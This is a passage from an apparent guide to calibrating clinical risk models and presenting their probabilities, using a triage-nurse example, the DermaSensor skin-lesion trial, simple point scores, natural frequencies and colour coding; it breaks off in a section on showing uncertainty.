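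The smallest repair changes only the intercept, as the Kenyan researchers did. It multiplies every child's odds by the same factor so that the average prediction matches the observed event rate. Because it estimates only one number, it needs less data than any other repair, but it can't correct errors that vary with the predicted probability. For the invented children, the factor is about 0.56. It lowers the prediction for the boy's group from 14 percent to 8, which matches the observed rate. But it also lowers the 50 percent group to 36, further from the observed 44 than before, and the 5 percent group, which was already correct, to 3.

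Platt scaling fits two numbers, A and B, to cases with known outcomes:

new probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(A × old score + B))

Platt scaling adjusts probabilities along a smooth S-shaped curve, so it normally keeps patients in the same order. Its two numbers can be estimated from relatively few cases, but the method fails when the model's error doesn't follow that shape. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows that Platt scaling can leave a model miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Temperature scaling is simpler and uses a single number to make all probabilities more or less extreme. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was often the most effective repair for neural networks, whose calibration had worsened as they became more accurate.

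Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. Suppose 3 of 10 children who scored 20 percent have an infection, but only 1 of the next 10 children, who scored 25 percent, has one. The method merges the two groups and gives all 20 children a probability of 4 in 20. Repeating this along the whole scale produces a stepped curve that can follow an error of almost any shape, but it gives some patients with different scores the same probability.

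With few cases, isotonic regression fits its staircase to chance patterns in the data. If none of the lowest-scoring children in the repair data had an infection, the method gives every later child on that step a probability of exactly 0, which a nurse should not be shown for a feverish child. *Beyond ECE* (2026) measured how often models put dangerously high confidence on wrong predictions. Six of 15 datasets had this problem before any repair, 11 had it after isotonic regression and only 3 after Platt scaling. In *Probability calibration-based prediction of recurrence rate*, a study of lymphoma patients, isotonic regression lowered the average error but raised the largest error, probably because too few patients had relapsed. *Predicting 5-Year Mortality After Prosthetic Joint Infection* reduces this risk by keeping the staircase between the lowest and highest event rates the researchers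 observed.

Isotonic regression still had the lowest ECE in three medical studies that tried both it and Platt scaling on separate test data, as the table shows. But it ranked patients slightly less well than Platt scaling in the brain-scan and dental studies.

| Prediction | No repair | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or treatment effect on brain scans | 0.275 | 0.084 | 0.077 |
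| Current childhood asthma | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Missed dental appointments | 0.147 | 0.057 | 0.052 |

The brain-scan figures come from *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics*. Platt scaling left the AUC at 0.887, so the model already ranked patients well before scaling, even though its probabilities were badly wrong. Isotonic regression lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.871, and the researchers kept Platt scaling because their sample was small. In *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma*, Platt scaling worsened the calibration of one of the strongest models, which was already well calibrated. Isotonic regression, with 1,638 cases to learn from, improved it slightly. The dental study, *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, tested recalibrated models on later appointments, and after Platt scaling the model still understated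 the risk, with an intercept of 0.30. Recalibration fits a model to the period the data came from, so it continues after release.

Designers can also refit the whole model on local patients. This improved the heart-artery model in Innsbruck, but Van Calster and colleagues recommend it only with a relatively large sample. Designers need to test any repair on cases that weren't used to fit it, because a repair tends to look better on the data used to fit it.

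### Correcting for a different base rate

Sometimes designers know that a tool is moving to a place where the condition is rarer, but have no local outcomes yet. Suppose the model learned from hospital children, 20 percent of whom had a severe infection, and the clinic's base rate is 5 percent. They can correct each probability with one multiplication:

new odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

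The old base-rate odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25, and the new ones are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Dividing the new by the old gives a factor of 0.21. A stated 60 percent has odds of 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 0.21 gives 0.32, which is a probability of 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or about 24 percent.

Counting children shows why this works. Among 100 hospital children with a stated 60 percent chance of infection, 60 have an infection and 40 do not. At the clinic, infected children are a quarter as common (5 percent instead of 20) and uninfected children are 1.19 times as common (95 percent instead of 80). Adjusting the group to match the clinic gives 15 infected and 47.5 uninfected children, so the corrected probability is 15 out of 62.5, or 24 percent. The same correction lowers a stated 14 percent to about 3, so the boy's screen would turn green.

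The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines this as a change in the share of each class but not in the features within each class. Infected children at the clinic must have the same mix of temperatures, breathing rates and oxygen levels as infected children at the hospital, and the same must hold for uninfected children. This is often false. For example, parents may bring children to a nearby clinic on the first day of a fever but to a distant hospital on the fourth, when the signs are plainer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses a disease outbreak as its example of a changed base rate, and the correction there also requires new patients to resemble earlier patients of the same class.

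The assumption failed badly in the Innsbruck test. The base rate there was 44 percent, compared with 31 percent in the patients used to develop the model, so the formula would have raised every probability. But the model's probabilities were already too high, so raising them would have increased the error.

The model also has to be calibrated where it was trained. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds passes through the correction unchanged. If a stated 60 percent was really 50 percent at the hospital, the right figure at the clinic is 17 percent, not 24. A wrong estimate of the new base rate also changes the result. If the rate is 8 percent instead of 5, the child's corrected risk rises from 24 percent to 34. Designers should treat the corrected figures as a starting point and check them against local outcomes as soon as they have some.

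### Getting a probability from a large language model

The nurse's model produces a probability as its normal output, but an LLM produces text. Developers have three main ways to get a confidence figure from it:

- **Token probability:** An LLM writes in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the developer can read the probability of "B". For a longer answer, developers often take the geometric mean of the probabilities of all its tokens.
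- **Stated confidence:** The developer asks the model to give a number, such as 80 out of 100, with its answer.
- **Agreement:** The developer asks the same question many times and counts how often the most common answer appears.

All three concern the model's answer rather than the patient. The probability that a model writes "sepsis" next is different from the probability that the patient has sepsis. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in the full title of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*.

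Token probabilities have separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence has. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100 depending on the model, whether or not the answers were right. For GPT-4o, the best of the nine, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.7 with stated confidence and 0.87 with token probability. The Brier scores were 0.10 and 0.09, so token probability was better at ranking GPT-4o's answers but only slightly more accurate as a probability. The researchers left out the Claude and Gemini models because their developers did not provide token probabilities at the time.

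Token probabilities also depend on the prompt used to measure them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token confidence was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. A reported token confidence is therefore of little use unless the developer also gives the exact prompt.

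Newer models state their confidence more accurately, at least on exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063, while GPT-4o had the highest at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4 percent, but fifth in calibration. Outside medicine, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, some of which could only be answered by luck. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the single human tester's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence.

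These good results may not carry over to harder tasks. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases with medical images, running each case 20 times. The table gives the ECE for the confidence stated with the first answer, for simple agreement, and for a combined score that multiplies agreement by average stated confidence.

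| Model | First answers correct | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated model in the exam study, but its ECE was more than five times as high here. Although the two studies used different prompts, the main reason is probably that the questions were much harder here while the model's stated confidence stayed high. An ECE measured on one task therefore can't be carried over to another.

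The combined score looks best, but Han and colleagues devised and tested it on the same 94 cases. The score also multiplies two fractions, so it is never higher than either, and lowering confidence in this way would improve the ECE of almost any overconfident model. Measuring agreement is also slow. Twenty GPT-5 answers took an average of 29 minutes of processing per case, although about 10 repetitions gave stable results. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, so agreement-based confidence can still be too high, as *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found on clinical problems that the tested models answered badly.

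Overconfidence is a particular concern with small models, which a clinic might use to run software on a tablet without an internet connection. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that older models, when tested on questions patients might ask about scans, expressed high confidence in 88 percent of their worst errors.

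Developers of an advisory system will usually have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Errors that the average hides

A model's probabilities can match outcomes overall but be wrong for every subgroup. Suppose a model gives each of 100 children a 14 percent chance of severe infection, and 14 of them have one. Fifty of the children are malnourished, and 12 of those have an infection (24 percent), compared with 2 of the 50 well-nourished children (4 percent). The reliability plot shows a perfect match at 14 percent, but the model understates the risk for malnourished children and overstates it for well-nourished children, who may be sent to hospital unnecessarily.

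Boie and colleagues found such differences between medical specialties. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. The exact figures are uncertain because each specialty had only 100 questions, but pooling the specialties would have hidden a threefold difference.

The remedy is to check calibration within each group that matters and repair it where necessary. Researchers call this goal multicalibration when the groups are many and overlapping. The suggested minimum of 200 events applies to each group, so a separate curve for malnourished children would require data on about 2,000 of them if 10 percent have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues describe perfect calibration for every combination of patient characteristics as utopian, so designers have to decide which groups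 to check first.

### When the operator has information of her own

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead someone who knows things the model does not. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves this mathematically. In an invented example of how this happens, the nurse looks at 300 children and notes whether she is worried before she sees the tablet's score.

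| Tablet's score | Nurse's own view | Children | Infections | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Not worried | 180 | 4 | 2% |
| 5% | Worried | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 20% | Not worried | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 20% | Worried | 80 | 16 | 20% |

The tablet is perfectly calibrated, because 10 of the 200 children it scores at 5 percent have an infection, as do 20 of the 100 it scores at 20 percent. The nurse's judgment is also sound, since 22 percent of the children she worries about have an infection, compared with only 4 percent of the others. But when she is worried and the tablet's score is high, she has usually noticed the same fast breathing that the score already includes, so her worry adds no information. When she is worried and the score is low, she has seen something the tablet can't measure, such as a child being limp and not drinking.

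Suppose the district has one ambulance and should send it when a child's risk is above 25 percent. Among children whose condition worries the nurse, the right rule is to call the ambulance for those with a low score but not for those with a high one. A sensible nurse would not arrive at that rule, because she expects a higher score to mean more danger. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in such cases nobody who trusts the advice more as its confidence rises can make the best decisions, however well calibrated the model is.

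A score is human-aligned if the actual risk never falls when the model's confidence and the person's own confidence each stay the same or rise. Multicalibration can achieve this by treating each level of the person's confidence as a group. The tablet would first ask the nurse for her view. For a child who worries her, it would then show a risk of 30 percent instead of 5 percent.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea with a card game played by 703 people. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile and gave their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but in two of them the researchers biased which cards players saw, so that the AI's confidence fit the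 players' own better or worse. Players whose first guess was poor ended up with the best choice at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups.

That comparison changes the players' evidence as well as the alignment. A fourth group gives a cleaner test, because it saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group's and only the AI's confidence differed. The researchers had adjusted that confidence by multicalibration, using the answers of 302 other players. The adjustment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved the players' choices by only about 2 percentage points. The gain might be larger with a finer adjustment, or smaller in a clinic, where a nurse's worry is harder to record than a guess about a card. Trying this in a clinic would require the tablet to record the nurse's opinion of each child before showing its advice, and to store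 what later happened to that child.

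## Turning a probability into a label, colour or score

Even when the model's probabilities match what happens, the designers have to choose how to show them to the nurse. Her tablet sorts children into two bands, green for probabilities up to 10 percent and red for anything higher. A band is a range of scores shown to the operator as one indicator value. Two colours are quick to read, but they hide differences between children that can matter to the decision.

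### What a band hides

Among the 1,000 invented clinic children, those with a red screen had an average 50 percent risk of severe infection. The nurse can't tell from the colour which of them were at higher risk. Of the red-screen children who scored 14 percent, as the feverish boy did, 8 percent had an infection, compared with 80 percent of those who scored 90 percent.

Two children who score 9.9 and 10.1 percent, on either side of the threshold, have almost the same risk but get different colours. A slightly loose oxygen sensor can move a child from one colour to the other.

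Bands also make it harder for the nurse to add what she knows. Suppose she notices a rash that triples the odds of a severe infection, and the model has no field for it. If the child's risk was 8 percent, it rises to 21 percent and he should go to hospital. If it was 1 percent, it rises only to 3 percent. The screen is green in both cases, so she can't tell whether the rash means he should go to hospital.

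### Setting the bands

Designers can limit these losses by working backwards from what the operator can do:

1. List the possible actions in order of urgency, and set a cut-point between each action and the next from the harm of each kind of error.
2. Run the model on cases with known outcomes that played no part in building it, and calculate the observed risk in each narrow range of scores.
3. Merge neighbouring ranges that lead to the same action.
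4. Work out what the lowest band does not rule out, and tell the operator.

For the nurse's three options, suppose the designers and the clinic agree on cut-points of 2 and 10 percent.

| Model's score | Children | Infections | Observed risk | Action | New band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | Send home | Green |
| 5% | 120 | 6 | 5% | Examine again | Amber |
| 14% | 50 | 4 | 8% | Examine again | Amber |
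| 50% | 50 | 22 | 44% | Refer | Red |
| 90% | 80 | 64 | 80% | Refer | Red |

The risk is now 0.6 percent in green, 5.9 percent in amber (10 of 170) and 66 percent in red (86 of 130). The boy moves from red to amber, but his group has only 50 children, so the designers should check that placement against more cases.

Merging the two highest groups doesn't change what the nurse does, since she refers all of those children. The hospital doctor who decides which child to see first may still want to know whether the risk was 44 or 80 percent, so the tablet can store the probability and print it on the referral note.

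The lowest band needs the most careful wording because operators stop looking when they see it. About 1 in 175 children with a green screen has a severe infection, and the result doesn't cover a broken arm or an illness that starts the next day. Even if none of 100 children in a band had an infection, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 percent. A usable green message would give the remaining risk, name the condition being screened for and list the signs that mean the child should return.

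### Two labels and a score for skin cancer

DermaSensor is a handheld device that helps primary care doctors decide whether to send a patient with a suspicious mole or other skin lesion to a dermatologist. The doctor touches its tip to the lesion, the device shines light into the skin, and a machine-learning model analyses the light that scatters back. The screen shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". It also shows a score from 1 to 10 if the result is "Investigate Further", and a higher score means the lesion is more similar to cancers in the training data.

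*Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Skin Lesions* (Merry, Croghan and colleagues, 2025) reports the device's main trial, which ran at 22 clinics in the United States and Australia. Primary care doctors scanned and biopsied 1,579 lesions that they suspected were cancer. Pathologists classed 224 of them (14.2 percent) as cancer. The device had a sensitivity of 95.5 percent and a specificity of 20.7 percent.

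The risk behind each label follows from these figures:

- The device flagged 95.5 percent of the 224 cancers, which is 214, and missed 10.
- It cleared 20.7 percent of the 1,355 other lesions, which is 281, and flagged 1,074.
- "Investigate Further" therefore has a risk of 214 ÷ (214 + 1,074), or 16.6 percent.
- "Monitor" has a risk of 10 ÷ (10 + 281), or 3.4 percent.

A doctor learns very little from "Investigate Further", because the device gives this label to 82 percent of lesions and the risk before the scan was already 14.2 percent. "Monitor" is more informative, because lesions with that label have about a quarter of the pre-scan risk.

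The score provides much of the information that the positive label leaves out. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.* (2024) reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which lists the number of cancers at each score. The table groups those counts.

| What the doctor sees | Lesions | Cancers | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 291 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Investigate Further, score 1–3 | 592 | 35 | 5.9% |
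| Investigate Further, score 4–7 | 456 | 84 | 18.4% |
| Investigate Further, score 8–10 | 240 | 95 | 39.6% |
| All | 1,579 | 224 | 14.2% |

Nearly half of the positive results have scores of 1–3, and their risk is much closer to that of "Monitor" than to that of a high score. Lesions with a score of 2 had a cancer rate of 3.3 percent, slightly below the rate for "Monitor".

The model's raw output had an area under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well a model ranks cases, of 0.79. The published counts, with ties counted as half, give an AUC of 0.78 for "Monitor" plus the ten scores, 0.75 for the four rows in the table and 0.58 for the two labels alone. Four well-chosen bands therefore keep most of the model's ability to rank lesions, while two labels with this cut-point lose most of it.

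The cut-point can still be right. By the rule used for the nurse's threshold, referring lesions with scores of 1 to 3 while monitoring the "Monitor" group makes sense if a missed cancer is between about 16 and 28 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Below 16, the doctor should refer only lesions that score 4 or more. Above 28, she should refer every lesion and doesn't need the device. The FDA accepted the low specificity because a missed cancer, particularly a melanoma, is so much worse than a false alarm. Without the device, the doctors in the trial had a sensitivity of 83.0 percent and a specificity of 54.2 percent. The FDA estimates in its summary that their specificity would have had to fall to 9.0 percent for them to match the device's sensitivity.

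A ten-point score also looks more precise than the device is. In a separate study, doctors scanned the same 64 lesions repeatedly. Agreement between scans was below 37.5 percent for every score from 1 to 8 and reached 62.5 percent only for a score of 10. Agreement on a negative result was 46.0 percent, so a doctor who gets "Monitor" and scans again may well see "Investigate Further". Designers should test repeatability before they decide how many bands to show, because doctors can't rely on a difference that disappears on the next scan.

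### What "Monitor" does not rule out

An overall risk of 3.4 percent combines some cancers that are much more dangerous than others. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common cancer in the trial, rarely spreads, while melanoma can kill quickly once it spreads. The device found 88 of 90 basal cell carcinomas and 84 of 86 squamous cell carcinomas, but only 24 of 29 melanomas.

Five of the 291 "Monitor" lesions (1.7 percent) were melanomas, compared with 1.8 percent of all lesions in the trial, so 291 lesions chosen at random would have included about as many. This comparison is very uncertain because there were only 29 melanomas in the trial. The device did better in patients aged 40 and over, the only group for which the FDA authorised it. In that group, 1.7 percent of "Monitor" lesions were melanomas or severely atypical moles, compared with 3.0 percent of all lesions. A doctor who reads "Monitor"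 as "not melanoma" would still be relying on the device to rule out melanoma, which it does poorly.

The labels change what doctors decide. In one of the studies that Innolitics reproduces, 108 primary care doctors judged photographs of 50 lesions with and without the device's output. The output raised the share of cancers they would refer from 82.0 to 91.4 percent, but lowered the share of harmless lesions they would leave alone from 44.2 to 32.4 percent. In another study, 77 doctors judged photographs of mostly pigmented lesions before and after seeing the output. They added a referral for a cancer in 248 decisions but withdrew one in 49. They might have withdrawn fewer if the screen had shown that a few in every hundred lesions with a "Monitor" result are cancer.

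The label "Monitor" also does not specify who should check the patient again or when. A clinic that buys the device has to decide both, or patients given that label may be sent home without follow-up.

### The same labels for other patients

Suppose a clinic scanned every mole on every patient, and only 2 percent of the lesions were cancer. The FDA did not authorise the device for such screening. If it kept the accuracy it had in the trial, 10,000 lesions would give these results:

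| What the doctor sees | Lesions | Cancers | Risk at a 2% base rate | Risk in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 2,041 | 9 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Investigate Further, score 1–3 | 4,060 | 31 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Investigate Further, score 4–7 | 2,766 | 75 | 2.7% | 18.4% |
| Investigate Further, score 8–10 | 1,133 | 85 | 7.5% | 39.6% |

Lesions labelled "Investigate Further" would have a 2.4 percent risk of cancer overall, and the clinic would refer almost 8,000 lesions to find 191 cancers. Even lesions scoring 8 to 10 would have about half the risk of an average lesion in the trial. The FDA warns in its summary that the cancer rates at each score depend on how common cancer is and should not be used as predictions outside the trial.

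The recalculation changes only the base rate, but accuracy is likely to change too. The trial included only lesions that had worried a doctor enough to justify a biopsy, so it left out the obviously harmless ones. A device might clear those easily, which would make its specificity higher in ordinary use. It might also flag every lesion of a kind that wasn't in its training data. The trial also left out cancers that doctors didn't suspect and so never biopsied, and these may be harder for the device to detect.

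Two studies of an elastic scattering spectroscopy device, both on lesions that patients chose themselves, produced very different results. *Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Patient-Selected Lesions Concerning for Skin Cancer* (Tepedino, Baltazar and colleagues, 2024) tested the device at one primary care site with funding from its manufacturer. *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage* (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested it at three dermatology offices.

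| | Merry and colleagues | Tepedino and colleagues | Jaklitsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the lesions | Primary care doctors | Primary care patients | Dermatology patients |
| Cancers | 224 of 1,579 | 10 of 155 | 22 of 150 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Specificity | 20.7% | 60.7% | 9.4% |
| Risk with "Investigate Further" | 16.6% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| Risk with "Monitor" | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0 of 12 lesions |
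| AUC | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

At the primary care site, the higher specificity partly offset the lower base rate. With the main trial's accuracy and a base rate of 6.5 percent, about 8 percent of lesions labelled "Investigate Further" would be expected to be cancerous, but the observed figure was 13.6 percent. At the dermatology offices, 138 of the 150 lesions got the positive label, and the risk of cancer among them was 15.9 percent, only slightly above the 14.7 percent among all 150. The 138 included all 15 actinic keratoses, rough patches that can become cancer but that the study counted as benign.

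Both studies are less reliable than the main trial because most lesions were not biopsied. Dermatologists judged whether those lesions were benign, so a cancer they missed would count as a correct "Monitor" or a false alarm. The sensitivity figures are also uncertain because there were few cancers.

The AUC was nearly the same in all three studies, so the model ranked lesions about equally well in each, but the same cut-point gave specificities from 9.4 to 60.7 percent. At the dermatology offices, Jaklitsch and colleagues found that treating only scores of 7 to 10 as positive raised specificity to 67.2 percent, with a sensitivity of 86.4 percent. That cut-point missed 3 of the 22 cancers, including 1 of 3 melanomas, so it would need a larger study before anyone adopted it. A clinic that checks the score bands on its own patients can move the cut-points without retraining the model.

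Sensitivity can also fall in a new setting. *Protocol for the MoleMate™ UK Trial* describes a scoring system for images from another skin scanner. The system found 94.4 percent of melanomas in patients referred to a skin cancer clinic but only 66.7 percent in primary care. The developers wrote a new scoring algorithm to allow for the harmless growths that are more common in primary care.

Poor specificity can also lead a company to stop selling a device. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* (Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert, 2024) compares DermaSensor with two earlier devices for dermatologists. MelaFind had a specificity of 9.9 percent, and its maker discontinued it partly because it led to unnecessary biopsies. Nevisense had a specificity of 31.3 percent and was still on sale in 2024.

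### Replacing the model with a short score

Banding leaves a complex model in place and simplifies what it shows. Designers can instead simplify the model, so that the operator adds up a few points on paper and can see where the total came from. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the yearly stroke risk of people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A small table turns the total into a risk:

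| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke risk | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

An 80-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure has 3 points, and so does a 60-year-old with diabetes who has had a stroke. Giving them the same score loses information, just as a band does, but their doctor can see why the totals match and what the score leaves out.

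Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, measured what such a simplification costs in a different field. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the defendant or set bail, which many defendants can't pay and so wait for trial in jail. The researchers used 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from one large city and predicted who would fail to appear in court. They built their rule in three steps:

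1. Select a few factors, in this case age and the number of earlier failures to appear.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each factor a weight.
3. Multiply all the weights by the same number so that the largest becomes 10, then round them to whole numbers.

| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
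| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

With a cut-off of 10.5, a 23-year-old who has missed court once scores 12 and faces bail, while a 35-year-old with the same record scores 8 and is released without bail. Anyone can also see that the rule never sets bail for a person over 50, however often he has failed to appear, because his score can't exceed 10. People might not have noticed this in a model with 64 inputs, but here a judge who objects can say so before the court adopts the rule.

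Jung and colleagues compared the rule with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, using all 64 recorded features except race. The two performed almost identically at every release rate. At the 10.5 cut-off, the rule would have released 84 percent of defendants, while judges released 69 percent. This would have roughly halved the number who faced bail, and the estimated share who failed to appear would have risen only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent.

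That last figure is an estimate, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers filled the gaps with a statistical model, assuming that judges had no important information beyond the recorded features. If judges detained people who seemed unreliable in person, the true failure rate under the rule would be higher than estimated. This problem affects the comparison between the simple and complex models less, because both used the same records.

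The researchers also tried the method on 22 public datasets. Simple rules were competitive on many of them, but may not be on a new problem. A short score is most likely to work when a few recorded facts carry most of the useful information, as age and past behaviour seem to for predicting court attendance. It can't replace DermaSensor's model, whose input is a spectrum of scattered light that no doctor could read.

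Rounding can also spoil a score's probabilities. Suppose fast breathing adds 1.4 to the log odds of a severe infection and vomiting adds 0.6. Rounded to whole numbers, both add 1, so the score multiplies the odds by 2.7 for either sign instead of by 4.1 for fast breathing and 1.8 for vomiting. Ustun and Rudin warn that such damage to calibration can be difficult to repair. Their method searches directly for the best combination of small whole-number points instead of rounding at the end, and it can prove that no better score exists for the training data under the designer's limits. If that score is still poor, the designer knows the limits are too strict and can allow another input. A simple score needs the same calibration check on new cases as a complex model.

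### Numbers, words and the question "of what?"

Designers may show a risk beside the label. A natural frequency gives the risk as a count within a group, so the reader doesn't have to combine separate percentages. For DermaSensor, those percentages would be a base rate of 14.2%, a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%. In natural frequencies, 142 of every 1,000 suspicious lesions are cancer, and the device flags 136 of these along with 680 harmless ones. The reader can see that 136 of the 816 flagged lesions are cancer.

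*Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 1998) tested 48 physicians on diagnostic problems. The physicians worked out the right risk in 10 percent of cases when the problems used percentages and 46 percent when they used natural frequencies. A later review, *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017), found a similar improvement across many studies, but from about 4 percent correct to only about 24 percent.

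Those experiments asked people to calculate the risk, which an operator shouldn't have to do. The screen can show the risk as "About 17 in 100 lesions with this result are cancer." All bands should use the same denominator. A reader who sees "1 in 29" for one band and "1 in 17" for the next may think the first risk is higher because 29 is the larger number. The same risks, rounded to "3 in 100" and "6 in 100", are hard to confuse.

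People attach very different numbers to words such as "rare" and "likely". In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (2004), Knapp, Raynor and Berry tested the European Union's official terms on 120 patients who took statins. Patients who read that constipation was a "common" side effect put the risk at 34.2 percent on average, while those who read that it affected 2.5 percent of patients put it at 8.1 percent. For pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, patients given the word "rare" estimated the risk at 18 percent on average, while those given the figure of 0.04 percent estimated it at 2.1 percent. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the patients given words did so by much more. For the same reason, a label such as "high risk" on the nurse's tablet needs a number beside it.

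Even a clear percentage can mislead readers who don't know its reference class, the set of things it is a percentage of. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked people in five cities what that forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about 3 in 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where most people chose that meaning. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 percent of the time, followed by rain over 30 percent of the area.

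A nurse or mother could misread "14 percent infection risk" as a measure of how severe the infection is or how sure the computer is. "Of 100 children with readings like his, about 14 have a severe infection now" is clearer because it states the group, the event and the time. Similarly, a doctor could mistake a DermaSensor score of 7 out of 10 for a 70 percent chance of cancer, but in the trial, 28.2 percent of lesions with that score were cancer. If a score isn't a probability, designers should avoid a scale that resembles one, or print the observed risk next to the score.

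### Colour

Red, amber and green work well for three actions in order of urgency, and AI Consult, the tool for clinicians in Kenya, uses them. But many people associate green with safety, so colouring "Monitor" green could mislead them about a result with a cancer risk of 3.4 percent. The colours also don't show how much the risk differs between bands. In the nurse's new bands, risk rises by about 5 percentage points from green to amber and by about 60 from amber to red.

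A scale with many colours is harder to read because the order of hues isn't obvious. *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (Borkin, Gajos and colleagues, 2011) tested how well medical students could find dangerous regions in coloured diagrams of heart arteries. On flat diagrams, the students found 62 percent of the regions with the usual rainbow colours and 91 percent with a palette that made dangerous values stand out. They were searching pictures rather than reading a single label, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a tablet. Even so, shades from light to dark would suit a 1-to-10 score better than ten rainbow colours, because people can see their order.

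About 1 in 12 men of northern European descent has difficulty telling red from green, and sunlight or a cheap screen can make colours hard for anyone to distinguish. The tablet should show a written instruction beside each colour and give each band its own shape or position on the screen. If the nurse sees "Examine again in two hours" next to an amber triangle, she can act correctly even when she can't make out the amber.

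## Showing uncertainty and refusing to advise

If a tablet shows only an amber triangle when a nurse assesses a feverish boy, the nurse knows to be cautious but not why. The boy's readings may not show clearly whether he needs a hospital, he may be unlike any child in the training data, or the oxygen sensor may have slipped off his finger. Each problem has a different remedy, so the tablet should show a separate message for each.

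### Three problems and what to do about them

| Problem | What the tablet could show | What the nurse should do |
|---|---|---|
| The case is uncertain | "These readings do not settle whether he needs hospital." | Examine him again in two hours, or refer him now if he can't travel later |
| The case is outside what the designers tested | "This tool is for children aged 2 months to 5 years. Do not use it for this baby." | Follow the clinic's usual guideline or phone the district doctor |
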